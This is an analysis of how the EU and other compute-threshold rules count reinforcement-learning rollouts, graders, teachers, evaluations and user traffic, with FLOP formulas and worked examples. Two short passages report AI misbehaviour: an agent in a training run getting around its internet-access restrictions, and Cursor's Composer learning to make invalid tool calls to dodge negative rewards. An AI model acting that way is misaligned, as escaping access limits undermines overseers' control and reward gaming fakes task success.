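A hypothetical model shows how much the rules differ. Suppose its developer used the following amounts of compute, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

- 7 for pre-training
- 0.5 for the trainer in reinforcement learning
- 2 for rollouts
- 1.5 for private, reusable synthetic data written by one of its older models

| Rule | What counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, cumulative measure | All four items | 11 |
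| Commission, narrower measure | Pre-training and the trainer, plus rollouts on the broader reading | 7.5 or 9.5 |
| Erben and colleagues | Pre-training, the trainer and rollouts | 9.5 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Pre-training and the trainer; the other items are unclear | 7.5 to 11 |
| Casper and colleagues | All four items, plus work such as discarded experiments | More than 11 |
| California's SB 53 | Pre-training, the trainer and probably rollouts; synthetic data is unclear | Probably 9.5 or 11 |

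The EU's threshold in these units is 10, and the model exceeds it under the Commission's cumulative measure, with a total of 11. If the developer relabelled its rollouts as reusable synthetic data, that total would not change, but the total under Erben and colleagues' test would fall from 9.5 to 7.5.

### Arguments for and against counting rollouts

The simplest argument for counting rollouts is that reinforcement learning can't update the model without them. They are also made for one model at one stage of its training and become less useful as the weights change, whereas a textbook or a collection of web pages can help train any number of models.

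Another reason to count rollouts is that compute thresholds are meant to track capability, and the compute used for rollouts is part of how reinforcement learning makes a model more capable. If rollouts didn't count, a developer could move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning and report a lower total for an equally capable model. Casper and colleagues expect developers to look for this kind of gap whenever a low figure lets them avoid regulation.

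Developers routinely count the forward passes in pre-training as training compute, even though those passes don't change the model's weights. This weakens the objection that generating rollouts isn't training because no weights change while the model writes an answer. Only the optimiser changes weights, and a rule that counted only the optimiser's compute would leave out nearly all the compute in pre-training.

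A stronger version of this objection rests on a real technical difference, but one that matters little for a measure of capability. In pre-training, the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass just before it. In reinforcement learning, the trainer usually runs its own forward pass over the finished answer, so it doesn't need the generator's intermediate results. Generating a rollout could therefore be closer to producing training data than to training on it. But the compute still went into making this particular model better, and the developer would not have used it otherwise.

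Purchased data creates a harder problem. Suppose two developers each need a million worked solutions to maths problems. One generates them with its own model, and the other buys them. If only the first has to count the compute used to generate them, two similar models will have different totals, and developers will have a reason to buy data instead of generating it.

Casper and colleagues would also count purchases and queries to other companies' models. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data likewise makes no exception for data from outside the company. A buyer may not know how much compute the seller used or how many answers the seller discarded. In such cases, the AI Office's draft allowed reasonable estimates if the developer documented its method.

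Human-written data still adds no FLOP, however much it costs, which is why Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for compute and money. Bought solutions are also an imperfect substitute for rollouts, because they don't come from the model's current weights. The objection does show that the accounting can be inconsistent, but most of the inconsistency comes from leaving out bought data, and a regulator can fix that by counting the compute used to produce that data.

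Counting rollouts also takes work, particularly when they run on several clusters or use chips borrowed from serving customers. Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on large uses of compute because detailed monitoring is expensive. Large rollout runs are such uses. The developer already has much of the information, since the trainer needs the tokens of every answer it uses, and some systems record which version of the weights generated them. Measuring the chip time of rollouts on shared hardware is harder, but a developer can often estimate their FLOP from the number of tokens.

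A final objection is that counting rollouts would bring too many models above the threshold. Erben and colleagues think the 10^25 FLOP threshold already covers too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommend raising it to 10^26. They also find that compute is a less reliable guide to capability after pre-training, partly because some forms of post-training improve models greatly with little compute. Both points support reviewing the threshold or testing capabilities directly. Excluding rollouts would be a poor way to correct the threshold, because it would reduce each model's counted compute according to how much reinforcement learning the developer used, not how capable or risky the model was.

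### Pauses and treaties that separate training from inference

Whether rollout generation counts as training also matters when a company promises to stop training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had put reinforcement learning aimed at deployment on a two-week pause. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

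A pause on reinforcement learning clearly stops the trainer, but if its rules mention only "training", it may not stop the generator. A company could then keep producing answers during the pause and train on them later. The answers would all come from the weights the model had when the pause began, but *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison suggests that they could still help when training first resumed.

OpenAI used broader wording in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The pause covers rollouts in which one of these models runs code or searches the web, whether OpenAI calls them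 training or inference.

It is less clear whether the pause covers a rollout without tools. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, the pause covers such a rollout only if it counts as training. If the phrase applies to all three activities, the pause may not cover the rollout at all. A commitment that listed "generating answers for use in training" would avoid both problems.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, proposes restricting the scale of AI training while letting people continue to use existing AI applications. An agreement of this kind has to specify whether rollouts count as training, because generating them uses the same computation as running those applications.

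If a limit counted only the trainer's compute, a country with INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to training could do at least five times as much reinforcement learning as it could if the limit also counted rollouts. It could run the generators in data centres that the agreement allowed for inference. To count the rollouts, inspectors would need to know what those data centres generated and whether any of it later reached a trainer.

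## Borderline cases: discarded samples, graders, teachers, evaluations and user traffic

Reinforcement learning uses compute for more than the rollouts used to train the model. Generators produce answers that a filter rejects, other models score the rest, and some runs fail and produce nothing. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines settle a few of these cases in paragraphs 120 to 122 of the annex, and paragraph 122 lists compute that developers need not include in the cumulative measure. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, which may be an error or may refer to a revised version, so a declaration should state which version it follows.

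For a doubtful item, the guidelines and the study by Erben and colleagues support this procedure:

1. Trace what the computation produced. If none of its weights, text, scores or selections reached an update that survives in the released model, leave it out.
2. If something did reach such an update, count the computation, including any samples that lost out in a selection.
3. Check whether the Commission excludes the item by name, and apply the exclusion only to what it names.
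4. If the answer still depends on how one reads the rules, give the item its own line in the declaration and state the assumption.

The second step follows from the European Commission's general rule on compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The fourth matches the Commission's request that developers document their assumptions. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30% because compute is difficult to measure, but developers can't use that margin to leave out compute they know they should count. The Commission also says it will always need to assess individual cases, so no procedure can guarantee the answer.

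### Discarded rollouts

In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to get the 10. Yet paragraph 122 excludes failed synthetic data generation experiments whose results the developer discards. A developer therefore counts the compute for all 100 samples if it keeps just one, but may count none of it if it discards them all.

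The sensible unit for a failed experiment is the whole run, not a single group of rollouts. A GRPO group of 16 wrong answers, for example, provides no training signal but still counts towards the total. The Commission excludes failed experiments because they improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and nobody studies one group of wrong answers in a run of five million. If a developer could call each such group a failed experiment, a run on hard problems could lose most of its rollouts from the total.

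Developers discard some finished rollouts for engineering reasons. Motif's trainer, for example, discards answers more than one update old. The Commission counts discarded data regardless of why the developer discarded it, and an estimate based on chip time would include these answers anyway. They count even though they weren't rejected in a selection step and, strictly speaking, the developer didn't need them to obtain the ones it kept. The argument for counting is weaker for half-written answers lost in a crash, because they never became data.

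Erben and colleagues see discarded samples as a reason not to count synthetic data. One developer might keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100, so two similar data sets can take very different amounts of compute to generate. Erben and colleagues are right that an outsider can't work out this compute from the finished data, but the developer that ran the generator can count every token generated.

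### Abandoned and rolled-back runs

Suppose a developer has spent 10^24 FLOP on a reinforcement learning run when the model's scores collapse. The developer deletes the weights, lowers the learning rate and starts again from the same initial model. Nothing from the first run is kept except what the staff learned about the learning rate, so the developer can leave that run out of its training compute. Erben and colleagues also recommend ignoring discarded branches, though Casper and colleagues would count them.

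This reading has one weak point, because the Commission gives exploratory research as its example and a failed production run was not meant as research. But the Commission's list consists of examples, and the failed run helped the final model in the same indirect way as exploratory research.

The answer changes if the developer saves anything from the failed run. If it fine-tunes the starting model on the run's best answers before trying again, those answers are private synthetic data, and the compute used to generate all the answers it chose from counts as training compute.

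Suppose a developer finds at step 600 that the model has been exploiting a flaw in the grader since step 500, and rolls back to the weights saved at step 500. The first 500 steps still count. The developer can leave out the next 100 because they don't affect the restored weights, provided later training doesn't use the answers generated in those steps.

Automated searches are harder to classify. A program might run ten copies from the same checkpoint, keep the one that scores best and delete the others. No human learns anything from the other nine. The Commission's reason for counting all 100 samples seems to apply, since the program needed all ten copies to find the best one. But the Commission wrote that rule about data, and Erben and colleagues would ignore the deleted branches. This is a reason to report the compute for those branches on a separate line in the declaration.

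### Running a grader

Paragraph 122 excludes compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions, but doesn't mention compute used to run them. Running a grader can take as much compute as generating the rollouts. If the model in training writes 6,000 tokens, and a grader of the same size reads them and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before giving a score, the grader processes 7,000 tokens.

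On the better reading, the compute used to run a grader counts. A grader's scores determine which answers each update makes more likely, so running it contributes directly to the model's capabilities. The Commission also wrote "compute used to train" in its exclusions for auxiliary models and teachers, which would be an odd way to exclude the compute used to run them. Erben and colleagues also count inference by preference models whose weights stay fixed during training.

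Their Tülu example fits awkwardly with this because it leaves out GPT-4o's scoring. They may have meant to distinguish scores a developer stores before training from scores a grader gives to fresh rollouts. The Commission's general rule doesn't distinguish them, so the compute for both would count toward the cumulative measure.

The exclusion for training auxiliary models applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", but a model can act as its own grader, and a value function can share the model's weights. In either case, training the auxiliary part also trains the model. Read literally, the exclusion would remove compute that directly updates the released weights, which the Commission specifically tells developers to include. The two rules are consistent if developers exclude only the extra work for the auxiliary part and count every pass that updates shared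 weights.

### Teachers that score a student's rollouts

In one form of distillation, the student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates the probability it assigns to each token. The trainer then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas a grader might give one score for the whole answer.

The teacher scores the student's finished answer in one forward pass, but it is often much larger than the student. If the student has 8 billion weights, the teacher has 400 billion, and both use all their weights for every token, the teacher does about 50 times as much arithmetic to score a token as the student does to write it. A declaration that counted the student's rollouts but not the teacher's scoring would miss most of the compute.

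The rules mostly agree on teacher models. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but its general rule covers the compute used to run it. Erben and colleagues list distillation from a teacher's probabilities among the processes that depend on the student's current state, and they count the teacher's inference. If another company runs the teacher, the developer can't measure chip use and has to estimate the compute from the number of tokens and the teacher's likely size.

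When the teacher writes the answers itself, they are synthetic data. The Commission counts synthetic data if it is private, but Erben and colleagues leave it out.

### Evaluations that turn into training data

The Commission excludes "purely diagnostic processes" that don't improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If a developer runs its model on 1,000 programming tasks and only reports the score, that compute doesn't count as training compute.

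Suppose that a month later the developer trains the next version on the 200 transcripts in which the model solved the task. The evaluation is no longer purely diagnostic, and the transcripts are private synthetic data. The general rule covers compute that contributed "or will contribute" to the model's capabilities, so the total rises even though the developer used the compute earlier and for another purpose.

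Whether to count 200 transcripts or 1,000 is less obvious, but counting all 1,000 is better supported. Although the developer generated the 800 failures to measure the model rather than to find good examples, it chose the 200 by going through all 1,000, much as the developer in the Commission's example chose 10 samples from 100. A developer that might train on evaluation transcripts later should record how many tokens they contain.

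An evaluation can also affect training when its transcripts aren't used as training data. A developer might run the current model on candidate prompts, drop those it always or never solves, and train on the rest. The trial answers then help determine what the model learns. Erben and colleagues count compute used for active learning, in which the model's current performance guides the choice of data, and the Commission's word "purely" suggests the same treatment. Tests used only to decide whether to release a version remain diagnostic.

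### Rollouts reused on a second model

If a developer keeps its rollouts and trains a second model on them, the compute that generated them counts toward both models under the Commission's rule for private synthetic data. Each total describes one model, so this isn't double counting. Erben and colleagues' test, by contrast, depends partly on whether the rollouts are useful outside the run that produced them.

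*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much value language model rollouts keep. The main run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on maths problems for 1,000 steps. Each step used 256 prompts with 16 answers each, which makes 4,096 rollouts per step and about 4.1 million over the run.

The researchers saved every rollout and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. The copy made one update for each batch, in the original order, and learned from both right and wrong answers without seeing any scores. It still tracked the original's progress closely, with an average gap during training of between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks, including logic puzzles, which had a separate training run. Imitating wrong answers did no harm because each batch as a whole reflected the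 improving model's behavior, and right answers became more common from batch to batch.

Most of the archive wasn't needed to match the final model. Sheng and colleagues trained a copy repeatedly on only the last batch, which held 0.1% of the rollouts, and it came within one percentage point of the original on three benchmarks. On the logic puzzles the gap was 0.9 points, compared with 71.9 for the untrained model. But a model with 360 million weights needed the last 50 batches to come within 0.9 points, and a maze-solving model needed the last 10.

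The larger model's archived rollouts also helped train a smaller one, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights. On two maths benchmarks, the smaller model did about as well after training on the archive, or on only its last batch, as after ordinary distillation. On two harder benchmarks, training on the last batch alone gave worse results than distillation when the model had many attempts at each question.

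This is good evidence that rollouts can have value outside their own run, though none of the language models had more than 4 billion weights and the transfer was to a smaller model of the same family. The age of a rollout still matters. When a copy trained on the batches in reverse order, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as it reached the early batches.

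Reusability is therefore a poor reason to leave rollouts out of training compute. If it were enough, a developer could exclude its most valuable rollouts by showing that they also help another model, even though they came from the current weights and improved the model that generated them. That contribution is a better reason to count them than any claim that they are useless elsewhere.

### What happens to the compute behind reused rollouts

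The copies in these experiments show a gap in the Commission's rules. For the copy that trained on the last maths batch, a developer would count the compute used to generate 4,096 rollouts and to run the copy's own 200 updates. The developer could leave out the other 4.09 million rollouts and the original model's 1,000 updates, because paragraph 122 excludes compute used to train a parent model for distillation. A developer whose model was just over a threshold could therefore release such a copy and declare a lower total for nearly the same performance.

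The gap also affects developers that combine several models. Sheng and colleagues trained one specialist model in maths and another in logic puzzles. They combined the two by merging their weights and, separately, by training a single model on the last batch of rollouts from each. The best of three merging methods scored 71.2% on MATH-500 and 64.1% on the puzzles, while training on the rollouts scored 70.8% and 68.3%. Under paragraph 121, a developer that merges the weights counts all the compute that trained both specialists, but paragraph 122 allows one that trains on their rollouts to leave most of that compute out.

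The wording favours leaving out the earlier run, but the general rule and the purpose of the threshold favour counting it if the developer ran it to build the released model. Listing the earlier run on a separate line in the declaration would show the regulator both totals. The Commission can designate even a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other criteria.

### Published rollouts

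Paragraph 122 also excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. A developer might therefore publish its rollouts after training and subtract the compute used to generate them from its total. The Commission says it excludes this compute because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is a problem for someone who collects text from the web, but a developer can tell which rollouts it generated itself. The rollouts were also private when the trainer used them, often within minutes of their generation. The developer should still count their compute, while another developer that downloads them later can leave it out.

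### Answers to paying users that become training data

The coding company Cursor trains its models on the outputs they generate for customers. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its scoring, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if they reject it, and showing nothing earns 0. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version and collect the data for the next update.

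It later used a similar method for Composer, a coding model that can also read files and run commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The trainer updates all the weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version for serious regressions and, if the results are good, releases it to users.

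Because the cycles are short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. The company reports that in a comparison on live users, code edits that stayed in place rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The same answers are both inference for customers and rollouts for training, although the chips generated them only once.

A hypothetical example shows how much the counting rule matters. Suppose a model used 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP before release. After release, answering customers takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, including 0.9 × 10^24 for answers that are used in an update, and the trainer uses another 0.3 × 10^24.

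| Treatment of user traffic | Total |
|---|---|
| Count all of it | 15.5 |
| Count none of it | 9.5 |
| Count what enters an update | 10.4 |

Counting all user traffic as training compute would give two identical models different totals if one had more customers, even if neither learned from the extra traffic. The Commission's 100-sample rule doesn't require this, because the developer didn't need to answer every customer to get its training data.

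Excluding all user traffic is easier to defend, because the developer would have answered the customers anyway and recital 111 refers to activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". But every new version of Composer learns from the data before its own release, and the Commission's general rule depends on whether compute contributed to the model, not on why the developer first used it. Leaving user traffic out would also reward developers for moving reinforcement learning from simulated tasks to live customers.

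Counting only what enters an update is closest to the rules, but slightly too narrow. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded interactions in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a faulty request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. The discarded interactions had therefore shaped what the model learned. Jain's example raises a similar question. A decision to show nothing has a reward of zero, so it adds nothing to the simplest form of the update, but it is still part of the sample.

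A better measure is to count every answer that the developer scored or screened for training. If the hypothetical developer had rejected another 0.2 after scoring, its total would be 10.6. If it scored all its traffic, this measure would give the same total as counting everything, which would be reasonable because all the traffic would then be training data.

### Verdicts by case

These verdicts apply to the EU's cumulative measure.

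| Case | Count it? | Main reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that lose a selection | Yes | The 100-sample example covers them |
| Groups in which every answer gets the same score | Yes | They are part of a run, not failed experiments |
| Finished rollouts that are too old to use | Yes | The rule covers discarded data, whatever the reason |
| Run abandoned halfway, nothing reused | No | It contributed only lessons for staff |
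| Steps undone by a rollback | No, unless their answers are reused | Nothing from them remains in the weights |
| Branches deleted by an automated search | Unsettled | The 100-sample reasoning conflicts with advice to ignore discarded branches |
| Training a separate grader or teacher | No | Paragraph 122 excludes it |
| Running a grader or teacher | Yes | Paragraph 122 excludes only training them |
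| Evaluation used only to measure the model | No | It is purely diagnostic |
| Evaluation whose transcripts enter training | Yes, including rejected transcripts | They have become private synthetic data |
| Trial answers used to choose prompts | Yes | They determine what the model learns |
| Private rollouts reused on a second model | Yes, for both models | Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable data |
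| Earlier run that produced the reused rollouts | Unsettled for the second model | The distillation exclusion conflicts with the threshold's purpose |
| A developer's own rollouts, published later | Yes | They were private during training |
| Another developer's published rollouts | No | Paragraph 122 excludes public data |
| User traffic scored or screened for training | Yes | It supplies the training sample |
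| Other user traffic | No | It doesn't contribute to the model |

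## How to calculate the compute in a run with rollouts

A developer can estimate training compute by counting the arithmetic operations, using the model's size and the number of tokens it processed, or by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. Both methods work well for pre-training. In a run with rollouts, a developer using either method can accidentally leave out the compute used to generate the rollouts, and the chip-based estimate can also be wrong by a factor of two or more.

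### Why generating a token costs 2 FLOP per weight and training on it costs 6

In a forward pass, the model multiplies each weight by a number that represents part of the text and adds the product to a running total. One multiplication and one addition make 2 FLOP per weight for each token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this to put a forward pass at about 2P FLOP per token for a model with P weights. Generating T tokens therefore takes about:

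generation compute = 2 × P × T

The backward pass costs about twice as much, for a reason that Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, explain. In each layer, the trainer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before, and also how it depends on the layer's weights, so that the optimiser can change them. Each calculation takes another 2 FLOP per weight. Adding the forward pass gives 6, so training on D tokens takes about:

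training compute = 6 × P × D

Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves every compute figure. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, counts them as two because chip makers usually state peak speeds that way.

Erben and colleagues point out that the 6 falls to 4 for weights that the developer freezes, because the trainer no longer has to calculate how the error depends on them. If a developer freezes nearly the whole model and trains a small set of added weights, generation's share of the reinforcement learning FLOP rises from a quarter to about a third.

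The formula for generation assumes that the system keeps a key-value cache, so each new token needs only its own pass through the weights. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, give separate formulas for reading the prompt and writing the answer, and warn that generation is not equivalent to a single forward pass over the finished text. The two differ almost entirely in how long they take, since the paper's terms for each add up to nearly the same number of FLOP.

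### What the EU's formula leaves out

The European Commission's guidelines approximate training compute as 6PD for some large dense models, which use all their weights for every token. P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A more general formula multiplies the number of full passes by the operations in each, where a full pass is a forward pass plus a backward pass. Generating rollouts takes only forward passes, so a developer that uses either formula will leave out the compute used to generate them, even though the Commission's cumulative measure includes it.

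A small mistake in the guidelines could also lead developers to overcount compute. The text refers to full passes, but the formula below it begins with "Number of forward passes made during training". A developer that followed the formula literally would include the generator's forward passes and count each one as a full pass, at 6 FLOP per weight instead of 2.

Since the Commission lets developers choose their own method, the simplest solution is to add a term for generation:

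total = 6 × P × (pre-training tokens + rollout tokens used by the trainer) + 2 × P × (all rollout tokens generated)

Most rollout tokens appear in both brackets. This isn't double counting, because the generator and the trainer each process them.

### A model close to the threshold

Suppose a dense model has 50 billion weights and its developer pre-trains it on 20 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, it generates 12 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the trainer uses each token once. That is hundreds of times more than R1-Zero probably generated, and was chosen to bring the model's total training compute near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

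| Part of the run | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating rollouts | 2 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Updating on rollouts | 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Total without generation | | 9.6 × 10^24 |

The model is above the threshold with generation and below it without. The literal reading of the Commission's formula would give 1.32 × 10^25.

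The example has no grader or reference model. Each additional forward pass over all the rollouts by a model of this size would add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as generating them. Besta and colleagues include such passes in their formulas for GRPO's compute, and some trainers run another to recalculate the generator's probabilities. A figure based only on 6PD leaves out all these passes.

### The 30% margin

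The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that left out rollout generation, which is 11% of the true total of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, would report 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The 30% margin around that figure runs from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the true total. In purely numerical terms, the developer could report a figure below the threshold and still be within the margin.

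But a developer can't use the margin to leave out compute it knows about. If it has calculated 1.08 × 10^25, it can't honestly call 9.6 × 10^24 its best judgement. In practice, the danger is an honest mistake, because an 11% error looks harmless to someone checking for accuracy.

### Where the token formulas go wrong

Both formulas ignore the work of comparing each token with the text before it, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues show when this is safe. In a standard design, each layer has about 12d² weights, where d is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token. Passing a token through those weights takes 24d² FLOP. Comparing it with the rest of a text of n tokens takes about 2nd FLOP per layer on average, so the extra cost as a share of the basic cost is:

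extra cost = n ÷ (12 × d)

A 50-billion-weight model could have 62 layers and a width of 8,192. The extra compute would then be 8% for a text of 8,192 tokens, 33% for 32,768 and 133% for 131,072. If all the rollouts in the example were 32,768 tokens long, the compute for generation and updates together would rise from 4.8 to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. This increase of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP is larger than the simple calculation's figure for generation, and it would take the model over the threshold even without counting generation.

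The Commission's guidelines have a similar condition, but it compares n ÷ 12 with the number of weights instead of the width. A model with 50 billion weights would meet that condition for any text much shorter than 600 billion tokens, which in practice means every text. Developers should use the condition based on width.

Sources also disagree by a factor of two on how much compute to add for comparisons between tokens. Narayanan and colleagues count comparisons with every token in the text, including later ones that a language model can't use. Besta and colleagues count only the half that the model uses, and *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a paper on language model design, reaches the same lower figure by a different method. Whether a chip skips the other half depends on its software. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the lower count adds 33% and the higher count adds 67%, so a declaration should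 state which formula it uses.

Pre-training usually needs little correction because its texts are shorter. Erben and colleagues found that the simple formula and a detailed count differed by about 6% for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. Rollouts from reasoning models can be much longer, so this result doesn't show that the simple formula is accurate enough for them.

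For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, P must be the number of active weights. Using the total number of weights for DeepSeek-V3 would make the result 18 times too large.

The generator also processes the prompt, at the same 2 FLOP per weight per token. If 16 answers of 6,000 tokens each share a 1,000-token prompt, processing the prompt once adds about 1% to the generation compute, while processing it separately for each answer adds about 17%. The trainer normally processes the prompt with each answer, so its count should include those tokens too.

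Repeated reading matters more when a model works in many turns, for example by running code and reading the output. Suppose each of 20 turns adds 1,000 tokens. A system that keeps its cache processes 20,000 tokens. A system that loses its cache after every turn and rereads the whole history processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 210,000. In the second case, a count based on the finished transcript would miss more than 90% of the tokens processed.

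Speculative decoding can also make a transcript understate the compute used. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass. If the draft model guesses four tokens and the main model accepts two and adds one of its own, the main model has processed five positions to produce three tokens. That is about 3.3 FLOP per weight for each token in the transcript instead of 2, plus the draft model's compute. Generation is still faster because the extra arithmetic uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the chip waits for memory. A developer should therefore count all the tokens the model processed, including rejected guesses, not just those in the finished rollouts.

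### Counting chips instead of tokens

The Commission's other method uses this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

Suppose the reinforcement learning stage in the example lasts 4 million seconds, or about 46 days, on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. The trainer has 3,000 chips at 30% utilisation, and the generators have 6,000 at 5%.

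- Trainer: 3,000 × (4 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.30 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- Generators: 6,000 × (4 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.05 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer that set N to 3,000 would leave out all the compute used for generation. This mistake is easy to make when the generators belong to another team or are in another data centre. If the same chips alternate between generation and training, the developer can make the same error with L by using a log of the trainer's running time, which leaves out the hours spent generating.

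Using one utilisation figure for all the chips causes a different error. If the developer counted all 9,000 chips at the trainer's 30%, the result would be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning alone, more than twice the actual 4.8 × 10^24. The simple average of the two percentages, 17.5%, would also be too high, because there are twice as many generator chips as trainer chips. The correct average, weighted by chip time, is 13.3%. Calculating the compute for each group separately avoids the problem.

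Number formats affect this method too. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so generating in an 8-bit format doesn't reduce the FLOP, but it does change the chip's peak speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis of AI companies' spending for Epoch AI, uses peaks of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for an H800 chip in 16-bit formats and 1.513 × 10^15 in FP8. If a developer measured the generators' utilisation against the FP8 peak but multiplied it by the 16-bit peak, the result would be about 35% too low.

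When a chip runs 16-bit training and 8-bit inference at the same time, utilisation records can't separate them. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format in such cases, which may overestimate the total. The Commission's rule refers only to floating-point precision, so it is unclear whether integer operations count. Epoch AI includes them for older models that relied on them, and doing the same for rollouts would keep rollouts in the total if a developer switched to an integer format.

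Compute estimates based on chip counts can also include work that doesn't belong in the total, such as recomputation done to save memory during training. Narayanan and colleagues count this as one extra forward pass, or 2 FLOP per weight per token, the same as generating the token. The Commission excludes this recomputation but includes the generation of rollouts, so the developer needs to know whether its utilisation figure includes the recomputation.

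### Share of FLOP and share of chip time

In the example, generation accounts for 25% of the FLOP in reinforcement learning but takes 67% of the chip time. It uses only a fifth as many FLOP as pre-training, yet it takes 6.7 million chip-hours, while pre-training would take 5.6 million at 30% utilisation.

Both shares depend on how many of the generated tokens the trainer uses. If f is the number of tokens the trainer processes divided by the number generated, then:

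share of FLOP = 1 ÷ (1 + 3f)

share of chip time = 1 ÷ (1 + 3f × generator utilisation ÷ trainer utilisation)

The 3 is there because an update costs three times as much per token as generation. With utilisation of 5% and 30%, the shares are:

| Rollouts the trainer uses | f | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, twice each | 2 | 14% | 50% |
| All, once each | 1 | 25% | 67% |
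| One in three | 0.33 | 50% | 86% |
| One in ten | 0.1 | 77% | 95% |

Published figures for generation's share of compute are hard to compare unless they include the fraction of rollouts used for training. A developer that filters out most of its rollouts can spend most of its FLOP on generation, while one that updates several times on each answer spends a much smaller share on it, even if both spend most of their chip time generating.

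Filtering also affects whether a figure that omits generation stays within the 30% margin. It does if the missing compute is no more than about 23% of the true total. If the trainer uses every rollout once, generation exceeds that share only when reinforcement learning makes up more than 92% of the total. If the trainer uses one rollout in ten, generation exceeds it when reinforcement learning makes up more than 30%. Suppose the developer in the example trained on the same 12 trillion rollout tokens but had to generate 120 trillion to get them. Generation would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the threshold on its own, and a figure without it would miss 56% of the true total.

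### What utilisation to assume

Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, because generation uses chips less efficiently. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%, as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the distribution in their simulation. They don't explain the difference. They use these assumed ranges to convert FLOP into dollars, and the ranges for reinforcement learning cover the whole process rather than generation alone.

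The choice between the two ranges could decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. In the example, the 9,000 chips would have performed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed. With pre-training included, the range in the main text gives a total of 7.8 × 10^24 to 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP. The range in the appendix gives 6.4 × 10^24 to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is entirely below the threshold.

DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero allow a rough check. If the run's 5.3 million answers averaged 6,000 tokens, like DeepSeek's later maths examples, they totalled about 3.2 × 10^10 tokens. At 10 FLOP per active weight per token (2 to generate, 2 for the reference model and 6 to update), the run needed about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Its 101,000 chip-hours on H800s could have supplied 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at the 16-bit peak, so utilisation was about 3%. Doubling the answer length would double the utilisation. The estimate relies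 on a guessed length, but it fits the appendix better than the main text.

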